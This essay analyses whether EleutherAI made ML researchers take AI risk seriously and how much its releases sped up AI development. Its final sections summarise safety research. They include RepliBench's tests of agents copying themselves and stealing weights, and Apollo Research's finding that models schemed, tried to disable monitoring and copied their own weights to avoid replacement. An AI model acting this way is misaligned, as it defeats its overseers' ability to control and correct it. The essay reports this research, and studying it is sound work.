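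By 2026 ML researchers had more immediate reasons to worry about AI, and these are much more likely causes of any change of mind than EleutherAI, a Discord server started in 2020. In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international way to slow frontier development if necessary (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). Fortune (2026) described their main fear as AI systems that design their own successors while pursuing goals their makers did not intend. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention to safety (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". Sandle's article on the newest survey appeared two months later.

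### Why the averages can't settle it

Even without these rivals, the surveys could not detect an effect as small as the one Leahy describes. Suppose EleutherAI persuaded 50 researchers in a field of 20,000. That would raise the share who take AI risk seriously by a quarter of a percentage point. Now compare two surveys the size of AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 rounds, in each of which about 70% of people give some answer. If nothing has changed, chance alone will usually make the two results differ by up to

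$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{738} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{2778}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 percentage points, about fifteen times the effect. The true margin is wider, because only some of the respondents saw each question. So the flat results after 2022 don't show that EleutherAI failed, and the rise before then doesn't show that it succeeded. An effect large enough to appear in these surveys would have had to reach hundreds of researchers, and some of them would probably have mentioned it by now.

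### What would settle it

One could survey the people who joined the server in its first two years. They would say when they came and why, what they had thought about AI risk before, and what they had worked on since. The list would have to include those who left, since otherwise it would repeat the mistake in the example of the 100 members. It would also need a comparison group. Purohit first heard of EleutherAI on the Discord server of Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about ML papers, and many people there must have heard about it on the same day and never joined. Let $A$ be the share of joiners who take AI risk seriously and $B$ the share among similar people who stayed on Kilcher's server. The estimate is then

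$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

If concern rose from 30% to 50% among people who joined the server and from 30% to 42% among those who didn't, the server's estimated effect would be 8 percentage points, and that of GPT-3 and other causes would be 12. The two groups might still differ in other ways that affected their concern. People are also bad at remembering what they believed six years ago, particularly once a belief has become respectable.

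EleutherAI's archived Discord messages are dated, so a researcher could use them to trace members' views without relying on their memories. The researcher could pick out members whose first messages were about engineering and follow what they wrote about alignment over the next year. If Leahy is right, some of them began by dismissing it, argued, and then changed their tone. Established ML researchers should also have arrived in larger numbers after the releases of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and some of these newcomers should have moved into the alignment channels. If the newcomers only asked for help with the code, that would support the view that EleutherAI won a hearing for open models rather than for AI safety. The archive has gaps, since many members read without writing and others used pseudonyms. The researcher would also have to judge which jokes about the end of the world expressed real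 concern.

Neither method would isolate the effect of who makes the argument. To measure that, an experimenter could give ML researchers the same text and vary only the description of its author. For example, the experimenter could truthfully introduce an essay by Leahy as the work of someone who helped build GPT-Neo, as the work of the head of an AI safety company, or with just his name. The researchers would then say whether they wanted to read on, what they thought was wrong with the argument, and whether they agreed with it. If Leahy is right, mentioning GPT-Neo should make them read further and answer more carefully, even if they agree no more often. Adding a second version of the text, with the same argument in a more technical style, would show how much of the effect in Gates and Burns's study came from the writing.

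Such an experiment needs nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who read on. That is far more than 28, but AI Impacts has recruited several times as many. It already shows them an argument with Russell's name attached and could change the name for some of them. But the result would apply to today's researchers, almost all of whom have heard that AI might be dangerous. In 2020 the idea was unfamiliar and may have needed a trusted speaker much more, and nobody can run the experiment on the people who ignored it then.

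## How much the releases sped up AI, and how the gains compare

How much EleutherAI's releases sped up AI is easier to trace than what its members persuaded people of, because there are records of language models' dates, sizes and training data. These records can be used to test Leahy's claim, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 when it published the paper.

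### Who caught up with GPT-3

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, is the most thorough study of how such models spread. Cottier worried that the spread of AI would make a catastrophe more likely, so he had no reason to understate that spread. He counted a model as similar to GPT-3 if it predicts text and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. GPT-NeoX-20B took fewer, and he classed EleutherAI's project as an unsuccessful attempt to copy GPT-3.

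DeepMind was the first to catch up with GPT-3, and it did so without EleutherAI's help. It finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020 and kept it private for a year. EleutherAI released the Pile at the very end of that month, when Gopher's training was complete or nearly so, and DeepMind trained Gopher on its own dataset.

The table lists the main large models of the next two years by the month in which their makers announced them.

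| Announced | Model | Maker | Parameters (billions) | Free weights | Reported use of EleutherAI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 | Smaller versions only | None |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | No | None |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | No | None |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | No | None |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | No | Much of the Pile |
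| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | No | None in training |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 | No | None |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | No | None |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | For approved researchers | Parts of the Pile |
| June 2022 | YaLM | Yandex | 100 | Yes | The Pile, for a quarter of its text |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | Yes, with conditions | Members joined the project |
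| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 | On request | The Pile, for its English text |

Only one of the eight models announced before OPT-175B used the Pile, but three of the last four did. EleutherAI seems to have contributed little to the closed models and a good deal to the open ones. Size is a poor guide to these models' quality. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei and its partners trained it with about a sixth of the computation, and Cottier was 90% confident that it was clearly worse.

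Cottier initially called OPT-175B the first successful copy of GPT-3 because it scored only about two percentage points lower on average across 14 tests. He later said he probably would not have classed it that way, since users complained that it was much worse in practice, in some cases worse than GPT-NeoX-20B. By that stricter standard, copying GPT-3 in the open took even longer than the two years he reported.

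### What the Pile and the code were worth

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle for most developers was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of people who knew how to use it, and that data was not a serious obstacle. He estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost around $660,000, and that the computing for a typical project of this kind cost about thirty times as much. The Pile could therefore save a company some money and a few months of tedious work, but a company that could not afford the processors still could not train a model like GPT-3.

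Better chips sped up AI much more than the releases did. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million and that Meta's for OPT-175B, two years later, cost $1.7 million. Most of the difference came from a new generation of Nvidia processors. Sid Black originally told Cottier that EleutherAI would probably have copied GPT-3 if CoreWeave had supplied more Nvidia processors. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black lowered his estimate of the chance to 40 or 50%.

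EleutherAI's training code probably mattered even less than its data. Cottier ranked free software for training large models third among the things that helped developers, but he meant mostly Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX on both. Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience also started from Megatron-LM, and could have done so without EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues say that many language-model groups use EleutherAI's testing software, but that software measures models and does not train them.

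Still, small contributions can add up. Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for how datasets, tools and smaller models, each fairly harmless on its own, together make it easier to replicate a model that its owner has kept private. He advised AI developers not to publish large new datasets, and the Pile is a clear example of one.

The expertise members gained may have mattered more than anything EleutherAI released. Cottier thought that a team could build a model like GPT-3 if it had about $10 million for computing and around four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training billion-parameter models. EleutherAI taught that skill to anyone who turned up. Leahy guessed that only a few dozen people had it in 2020, and if he was right, even ten more was a large increase. Few of the members who learned it went on to build the biggest models, but some joined BigScience,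 and Ben Wang went to OpenAI. This kind of acceleration is hard to measure, and Leahy's 99% figure doesn't include it.

### What 99% would mean

Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, though he thought it could be anywhere between one and eighteen months. DeepMind had already begun scaling up its models. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 had added "an organizational push". Google could have built such a model earlier but apparently did not think it was worth doing.

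Suppose that those six months, about 182 days, are 99% of the total acceleration. Everything else then comes to

$$182 \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 1.8 \text{ days}$$

Leahy's 99% figure is believable for DeepMind and Google, which trained on their own text and had little use for GPT-J because they had much better models. It is less believable for Microsoft, Nvidia or Meta. If the Pile saved one of these companies just two weeks on a project that GPT-3 had brought forward by six months, it would account for 7% of the acceleration. Leahy's figure would then be too high, but he would still be right that GPT-3 caused most of the speedup.

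He was also slightly wrong about how it did so. According to Cottier, the excitement over GPT-3 came less from the paper than from the weeks after OpenAI opened its service, when people posted examples on Twitter of what the model could do. A model that people can try attracts attention that a paper doesn't, so a release can speed up AI even when it contains no new idea. EleutherAI's models were free to try, but their effect was probably small, because they got much less attention than GPT-3 and the other companies already knew about scaling by then.

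EleutherAI's clearest effect was on when people could download a good model. Facebook's larger FairSeq model appeared about six months after GPT-J, which came out in June 2021. Meta released a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, though not for commercial use, three months after GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out in February 2022. EleutherAI reported that GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among public models by the end of that year. One could therefore estimate that EleutherAI brought open models forward by three to six months. This may be too low, because Meta and BigScience were partly reacting to the secrecy of the leading companies, and EleutherAI had shown them that an open release was possible and popular.

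### Stability AI

The most serious charge of acceleration comes from the anonymous critics of Conjecture, who argued that EleutherAI had accelerated capabilities by playing a pivotal role in the creation of Stability AI. Stability AI became famous in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a free model that turns a written description into a picture. According to Fortune (2024), its founder, the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, won over two leading venture capital firms, Coatue and Lightspeed, by presenting the company as an open alternative to companies like OpenAI. It raised about $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023).

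Their best evidence is Mostaque's remark in the 2023 No Priors podcast interview *How can we make sure that everyone has access to AI* that "Eleuther basically split into two". One part was Stability AI and its people working on capabilities, and the other was Conjecture, which worked on alignment.

Mostaque is not a careful source. In the same interview, he said that Stability AI had more computing power available than Microsoft or Google. He also said "we released" GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but by his own account he started the company around the end of 2021, after GPT-Neo and GPT-J had come out. CoreWeave, not Stability AI, supplied the processors for GPT-NeoX.

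EleutherAI gave a different account in early 2023, naming three organisations that groups of its researchers had left to start: Conjecture, CarperAI and MedARC, which applies AI to medicine. Stability AI was not among them, though it did hire most of the server's text-to-image people. EleutherAI carried on as a non-profit, with more than twenty regular contributors working full time.

Money also went from Mostaque and Stability AI to EleutherAI. Mostaque told No Priors that before he had a company, he was giving jobs and computing time to people at EleutherAI and elsewhere. He considered coordinating these communities through some kind of collective, but dropped the idea after about a week and decided on a business. Stability AI later helped revive EleutherAI when the server had gone quiet. Some people belonged to both organizations, including Shivanshu Purohit, whom The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript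 of Currents 087* introduces as EleutherAI's head of engineering, with a day job at Stability AI.

These facts support a close relationship, with shared staff, shared money and a founder who got part of his idea from the server. They don't show that one group split in half. Mostaque might have been involved in AI even without EleutherAI, since he was paying for similar work elsewhere.

The technical link is also looser than the critics suggest. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. EleutherAI's members used it to steer image generators that had never been trained on text. The program makes a rough picture, uses CLIP to score it against the caption, works out which changes would raise the score, makes them, and repeats until the picture looks right. That July OpenAI published new image generators, believing they could draw only a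 fixed list of objects. According to EleutherAI, Katherine Crowson had combined them with CLIP six days later, and they could then draw almost anything.

This was a real advance, and it came from combining two models that OpenAI had thought safe to publish. But Stable Diffusion is based mainly on other work. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* credits CompVis (a German university laboratory) and the company Runway with the models and code, and Stability AI with paying for more computing power. On swyx backup pod, Mostaque named CompVis as the leader and EleutherAI's community as one of several contributors. EleutherAI says only that its members "seeded or contributed to" the model.

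Training Stable Diffusion was not exceptionally expensive. The main run took about 150,000 GPU-hours, according to a figure quoted in the No Priors interview, slightly less than the 176,000 for GPT-NeoX-20B. If Stability AI had not paid, another sponsor could have. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney had already shown how good AI-generated pictures could be, so an open version would probably have followed fairly soon.

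None of this involved GPT-Neo, GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI could have kept its language models private and still had an art channel for Mostaque to recruit from. Stability AI is therefore a much stronger argument against gathering so many capable people in a place nobody controlled than against publishing weights. It is unclear how much the company mattered for the risk of extinction. Mostaque thought images would be an important part of human-level AI, but Stability AI never led the field in language models, and Microsoft alone was putting billions of dollars into OpenAI. Stability AI probably added to the general rush of investment without changing who was ahead.

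### The 4chan chatbot

GPT-J was also misused in a well-known case. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, on whose Discord server Purohit had first heard of EleutherAI, trained the model further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. Kilcher then used bots running the model to post about 15,000 messages on the board in a day, without telling the people there. Kilcher also put the new weights on Hugging Face, which soon blocked downloads.

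EleutherAI had no account it could close to stop Kilcher from using GPT-J. Hugging Face could remove his version, but anyone else could make another from GPT-J and the same posts. The direct harm was modest because the board was already full of such messages. It was the kind of harm OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, and it did nothing to bring more powerful AI closer.

### Trazzi's sum

Michaël Trazzi seems to be the only person who has tried to weigh the harms against the gains. On LessWrong, after interviewing Leahy in 2022, Trazzi listed eight effects of EleutherAI and estimated a range for each, with 80% confidence that it contained the true value. The unit is the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 is as bad as publishing that paper and +1 is good enough to cancel it.

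| Effect | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Making ML researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Future open models built with the same infrastructure | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Making ML researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Core members moving to alignment work | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
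| Making alignment researchers more interested in methods for current kinds of AI | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A space where alignment had high status | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |

Even this favorable estimate contradicts Leahy. If everything apart from the GPT-3 paper did only 1% of the damage, the Pile can't have done more than about 0.01 units, and Trazzi's estimate is 10 to 40 times that. Trazzi may have been too harsh. If one unit is Cottier's six months, Trazzi's range for the Pile means a speed-up of roughly three to ten weeks, which seems a lot given that the leading laboratories didn't train on it.

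Trazzi added up the lower ends to get −1 and the upper ends to get 3.275, gave this as an 80% range for the total, and called EleutherAI plausibly good on balance. Trazzi admitted that probability does not work like this. The total reaches −1 only if things go badly nearly everywhere at once, and bad luck in one place usually comes with better luck in another. If the eight effects are independent and each range is symmetric and roughly bell-shaped, one should add the middles and combine the half-widths $h_i$ like this:

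$$h = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_8^2} \approx 0.84$$

The midpoints add up to 1.14, and the 80% range for the total is about 0.3 to 2.0. On these assumptions, Trazzi's wider range would contain the true total about 99.9% of the time. The corrected range is more favourable to EleutherAI than Trazzi's because it excludes zero.

But two of the largest gains are forms of the hearing that Leahy said he had won: the credit for interesting ML researchers in alignment, and the credit for a space where they could encounter it as a respectable subject. The next table shows the comparison without these two gains.

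| Effects included | Middle | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.1 | 0.3 to 2.0 |
| Without ML researchers' interest in alignment | 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.3 |
| Also without the high-status space | 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Also with half the credit for career moves | −0.35 | −1.0 to 0.3 |

In the last row, the server gets credit for the founders' skills but not for all of their choice of career, because they cared about alignment before they started EleutherAI.

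The two kinds of hearing also overlap. If the server interested ML researchers in alignment mainly by making it respectable, Trazzi counted much of the same gain twice. The two estimates would then also tend to be wrong in the same direction, but assuming that they rise and fall together widens the full range only slightly, to between 0.2 and 2.1, so the double counting is the bigger problem.

The largest harm on the list also needs revising. Trazzi feared that EleutherAI would publish more powerful models, but it stopped building larger ones that year. Removing this item and the two kinds of hearing would leave a range of about 0 to 1.1, which looks quite good. But the list omits Stability AI. Anyone who agrees with the critics about that company could fairly add it in place of the removed harm, which would bring the total back near zero.

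The unit, GPT-3's harm, is uncertain too. Suppose Trazzi's figures assume that GPT-3 sped up the field by six months, and the truth is eighteen, the top of Cottier's range. EleutherAI's harms stay the same in these units because they are measured as fractions of GPT-3's harm. Its gains don't depend on how much harm GPT-3 did, so each equals a third as many units. The middle of the total falls from 1.1 to about −0.3, even with full credit for the hearing. If GPT-3 sped up the field by only a month, the gains equal six times as many units as they do at six months, and EleutherAI's net effect looks very good.

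All of these numbers are based on guesses that Trazzi made soon after a long and friendly conversation with Leahy, and calculating with them doesn't make them more reliable. They still help identify where people disagree. Trazzi gave the hearing for AI risk a value of about 1.2, more than enough to make up for the GPT-3 paper. The other six effects cancel almost exactly, so someone who accepts Trazzi's values for them will approve of EleutherAI if they think it won the hearing and will be undecided if they don't. The public evidence that EleutherAI won the hearing is one engineer's account and Leahy's mention of some professors he did not name.

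## What became of the standing, and whether others could repeat it

By 2022 EleutherAI had given its three founders a reputation they had lacked two years earlier. Connor Leahy used it to start Conjecture and later to campaign for a ban on superintelligent AI. Leo Gao joined OpenAI and kept publishing research. Sid Black helped found Conjecture, then moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Comparing their later careers is a rough way to judge how long credibility lasts after someone stops doing the work that earned it.

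### Leahy's move into politics

Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022. Most of its staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers. Its backers included Nat Friedman, the founders of the payments company Stripe, Sam Bankman-Fried and Andrej Karpathy, and it raised about $10 million that year. Karpathy had been a founding member of OpenAI and had run AI at Tesla, so he was the kind of ML researcher EleutherAI might have hoped to impress. But he was one of several investors, and he could have invested because he thought the team was skilled, without sharing its worries about AI.

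Leahy and Black formally gave up running EleutherAI in early 2023, and Leahy took a seat on its board. In EleutherAI's announcement, he credited the group with giving him the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps. That spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction. He spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November and later gave evidence to Canada's House of Commons. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit he had advised.

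ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI, and names Leahy as its US director. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, though it isn't clear how much the briefings influenced it.

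Introductions of Leahy still often mention EleutherAI. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, presented him to its conference as Conjecture's chief executive and the "ex-head and co-founder" of EleutherAI. Improve the News, a small news site, calls him "best known" for EleutherAI and adds that he reverse-engineered GPT-2 at 24. It doesn't mention that his copy did worse than the smallest GPT-2. According to ControlAI's biography of Leahy, he first became prominent by founding a community that "built the first open-source LLMs" (large language models). This is true only if you exclude GPT-2, which OpenAI published in full in 2019. Democracy Now!, an American news programme, gives only his ControlAI title.

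Speakers and their employers often write such biographies themselves, so these are better evidence of what Leahy's side thinks will impress people than of what actually impresses them. They also suggest that a credential can become more impressive over time. A conference audience probably won't look up how well the GPT-2 copy scored, though an ML researcher can.

Leahy and Stella Biderman have both used EleutherAI's name in appeals to American lawmakers. Biderman asked the Senate for more public computing power and defended open models, while Leahy asks Congress to prohibit the most powerful future systems. One could consistently support both positions, since Biderman was talking mainly about existing models, but a lawmaker who trusts EleutherAI's record can't tell from it which policy to prefer.

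### Conjecture and the researchers it did not reach

In 2023 the anonymous critics of Conjecture complained that it had not published any peer-reviewed articles. It posted most of its findings on the Alignment Forum, a website for people who already work on alignment, even though many academics studied closely related questions. The critics thought all its public research combined amounted to less than one workshop paper. They also said they had heard that Conjecture overstated its stature among AI safety researchers when talking to governments. Their sources wanted to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot check this last charge.

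Conjecture's leaders called the document a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line, but offered to debate anyone on the record. They agreed that their research output had been weak, pointed out that they had already said so publicly, and did not dispute the point about peer review. They thought a disagreement about strategy had turned into an attack on their reputation because Conjecture had criticised people in the alignment field for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

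One commenter defended Conjecture, noting that it had labelled most of its posts as preliminary and arguing that demanding polished papers would push alignment researchers towards small, safe projects. This is a fair defence of the research, but Conjecture was still publishing mainly for people who already took AI safety seriously. Leahy, who ran the company, had credited EleutherAI's standing to its ML research only a year earlier. Even a friend of his from EleutherAI's early days, who rejected the attacks on his character, found few reasons in Conjecture's published work to recommend the company.

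Part of the problem was Conjecture's policy of keeping research private by default. When Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow, it withheld so many details that outsiders could not judge the plan. People who take AI risk seriously may have good reasons for secrecy, but ML researchers give credit for work they can inspect. EleutherAI could win approval from both groups only because it thought its models were safe to publish.

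### The founders who kept publishing

Gao's first major paper at OpenAI, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), written with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured what happens as a language model is optimised harder against predictions of what people will like. OpenAI had tuned a model this way to write summaries. Such predictions are never quite right, and writers on AI risk had long worried about the effect of optimising against them.

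Asking people to rate everything would have cost too much, so a large model stood in for them. Gao and his co-authors trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. They then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that the imitation rated highest. The more answers they chose from, the better the imitation's rating. The large model's rating rose at first, then fell. It followed a simple curve:

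$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the improvement in the large model's rating, and $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the imitation. The rating peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, and beyond that the formula implies that selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Larger imitations allowed more optimisation before this happened.

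This is the coffee robot's problem in a form an ML researcher can test. Anyone who doubts the curve can rerun the experiment, though it doesn't show that a system with a slightly wrong objective would resist being switched off.

Black also returned to technical work. In 2025 he was the first author of "RepliBench", a set of tests from the AI Security Institute that measures whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers without permission. The tests cover getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. None of the five models tested could do all of it. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks with ten attempts at each.

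Gao and Black have therefore stayed closer than Leahy to Leahy's own description of how to win a hearing. This doesn't mean that ML researchers listen to them because of EleutherAI, since Gao's paper had OpenAI's name and computers behind it, and Black's had a government's. EleutherAI probably helped both get those jobs, but after that the new employer's reputation would have mattered more.

There is no direct evidence on whether Leahy's standing with ML researchers has lapsed. Respect for finished work can last for years. Beren Millidge, a former Conjecture researcher, writes in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) that 2025 was one of Millidge's worst years for publishing papers, but that the old ones were cited more than ever. But researchers can cite a paper without asking its author about anything new. What Leahy learned about training networks in 2021 was rare knowledge that has since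 become ordinary, and people who stop working alongside practitioners gradually lose the ability to talk to them as equals. He may not mind, because he is now trying to persuade lawmakers, few of whom could ever have judged his engineering.

### EleutherAI as an institute

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023 because most of its contributors were worn out from doing serious research on top of a forty-hour job. Its funders were much like its old sponsors. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, Nat Friedman and the design company Canva. Biderman ran the institute with Curtis Huebner, who led the alignment work, and Shivanshu Purohit.

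EleutherAI now has a dozen or so regular volunteers and 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than the twenty-odd people who worked full time at the start. It reports more than 200 papers and over 100 million downloads of its models. Safety is one of its three areas of work, alongside open-source AI and the study of how models learn. In 2022 its publications were mostly about models and datasets, but they now include work on deception and on whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

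"Deep Ignorance" (2025) is a good example because it addresses an old objection to EleutherAI's releases, that anyone can retrain an open model to do harm. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, Stephen Casper of the AI Security Institute and eight colleagues tried to keep a model from ever learning certain dangerous things. They searched the training text for terms connected with biological weapons, ran the matching documents through a trained classifier, and removed those it flagged as dangerous. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

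They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and attacked them with further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for as many as 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated subjects. One obvious gap, which the paper acknowledges, is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it.

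The list of authors includes Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on DeepMind's Gopher and was by then the institute's chief scientist. Biderman and Quentin Anthony, who had both worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, are also on it. People with a choice of partners evidently thought EleutherAI worth working with three years after it stopped building ever larger models. They could agree on the project without agreeing about extinction, though, because it concerns people misusing a model, not a model escaping their control.

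The server has also become less suited to beginners. In 2020 a web developer could arrive from Reddit and end up removing duplicates from the Pile. EleutherAI now asks people who want to learn about AI research mainly to observe, and runs a mentored summer programme for newcomers.

### GPT-2 for $73

Leahy's first route to attention has certainly closed. Willison, in *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*, quotes a note that Karpathy wrote in January 2026 about the falling cost of training. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week in 2019, at about $8 an hour for each:

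$$32 \times 168 \times 8 \approx 43{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Karpathy could now train a model that beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests for about $73, using one eight-GPU machine for about three hours. The cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

If the same rate applied to GPT-3, whose final training run cost $12 million by Ben Cottier's estimate, a model as good would now cost

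$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{2.5^{6}} \approx 49{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

This is a guess, because nobody has shown that costs fall equally fast for larger models. Repeating all of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ operations would cost more, because the lower figure assumes that today's better data and methods make most of them unnecessary. A modern GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 219,000 hours, or roughly $660,000 at Karpathy's price of $3 an hour. Either way, a determined group could probably raise the money, but hardly anyone would notice the result, because much better models are free to download.

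People can also infer much less about someone from a copy. In the earlier example, experts were 200 times as likely as others to have trained a good model, so having one raised the probability that a stranger was an expert from 2% to 80%. But Karpathy's code is public, and somebody who understands very little can rent a machine and run it. If experts are now only twice as likely as others to have a trained model, the odds that the stranger is an expert are 2 to 49, or about 4%, and the stranger's emails would again go unanswered.

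Training a leading model would still impress people, but volunteers can't do it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the largest models since then have cost much more. EleutherAI used a fifth of GPT-3's computation to train its model on borrowed chips, but no cloud company is likely to lend volunteers a fifth of the computation that leading models use now.

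Copying GPT-2 had become worthless as a sign of skill unless someone did it faster than anyone else had. Karpathy took many of his improvements from a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, in which people compete to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The time fell from 45 minutes to under three within about a year. Jordan's own contribution, which he published as a blog post, was Muon, a way of adjusting a network's weights that stops a few directions from dominating each step. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters, and OpenAI hired Jordan.

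### What 2020 offered

EleutherAI began at an unusually good time. OpenAI had described how it built GPT-3 but had not released the model, companies were willing to donate computing power, and the pandemic had left many skilled people with free time. According to The Decoder's account of EleutherAI's recollections, the largest free model of this type then had 1.5 billion parameters, and most language researchers knew little about how to train one.

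EleutherAI had a reason to copy GPT-3 because OpenAI had published its method but withheld the model. That combination has become rare. Many models are still withheld, but their makers no longer publish the methods. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Groups that do publish full methods now mostly release the weights too, so anyone able to copy the model can download the original instead.

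Computing power for small experiments is easier to get than it was, and a machine like Karpathy's rents for $24 an hour. Free computing power on CoreWeave's old terms would be harder to get, because the company went public in 2025 and doesn't need thanks from a group on a chat server. People with the right skills are also busy, so Biderman's complaint about asking them to work for nothing would apply even more today.

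Millidge's company, Zyphra, is perhaps the nearest recent equivalent. It trains its own models, and none of its founders was famous or came from a large laboratory. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, Millidge can think of only one other AI laboratory that might have managed this. Zyphra raised money through research promises and hardware partnerships with large companies, a more developed version of EleutherAI's bargain with CoreWeave. But it has about 50 employees, has investors to satisfy, and is in the business of building more capable models. Someone who sought credibility by this route in order to warn about AI would have to do exactly the kind of work that EleutherAI's critics objected to. Millidge also does not share Leahy's warning. In the same essay, he calls today's language models little threat and fairly easy to align, and expects the harder problems to come from agents that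 keep learning after their release.

### Smaller models and better questions

Newcomers have done better by studying models than by building them. In late 2022 Lee Sharkey, Millidge and another colleague at Conjecture posted a short report on sparse autoencoders, a way of breaking a network's internal states into parts that people can understand. A list of numbers $x$ inside a language model usually mixes many ideas together. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that:

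$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The autoencoder learns the weights $W$, $D$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises using many entries of $f$ at once, so the autoencoder learns to describe each state with a few entries, many of which stand for something recognisable.

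The following September, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs, Robert Huben and Sharkey showed in a paper that this worked on language models. They had no large laboratory behind them, and used two of EleutherAI's small Pythia models, the larger with 410 million parameters. EleutherAI also provided computing time that CoreWeave had donated. Within weeks Anthropic published similar results of its own, and it later hired Cunningham. In 2024 Gao led a team at OpenAI that applied the method to GPT-4. Millidge reasonably claims some credit for starting this boom, which makes the critics' low opinion of Conjecture's research look a little harsh, although Sharkey had left Conjecture by the time the boom took off.

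Evaluations offer another way to gain standing, and they bear more directly on the argument for AI risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who had earlier written with Räuker about acceleration, founded Apollo Research in 2023 to test models for deception. Sharkey was a co-founder, and Millidge helped at the beginning. In December 2024 Apollo gave six leading models a goal and let them find documents suggesting that their developers would interfere, for instance by replacing them. Five of the six schemed in at least one test. Some tried to switch off monitoring, or to copy what they took to be their own weights to another computer.

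The tests were contrived, and most of them instructed the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Even so, they are evidence about AI risk itself, which GPT-J never was. A model is more likely to work out for itself that it should avoid being replaced if the argument about instrumental convergence is right. The same work therefore shows that its authors are competent and gives people a reason to agree with them, an advantage the AIDS activists also had.

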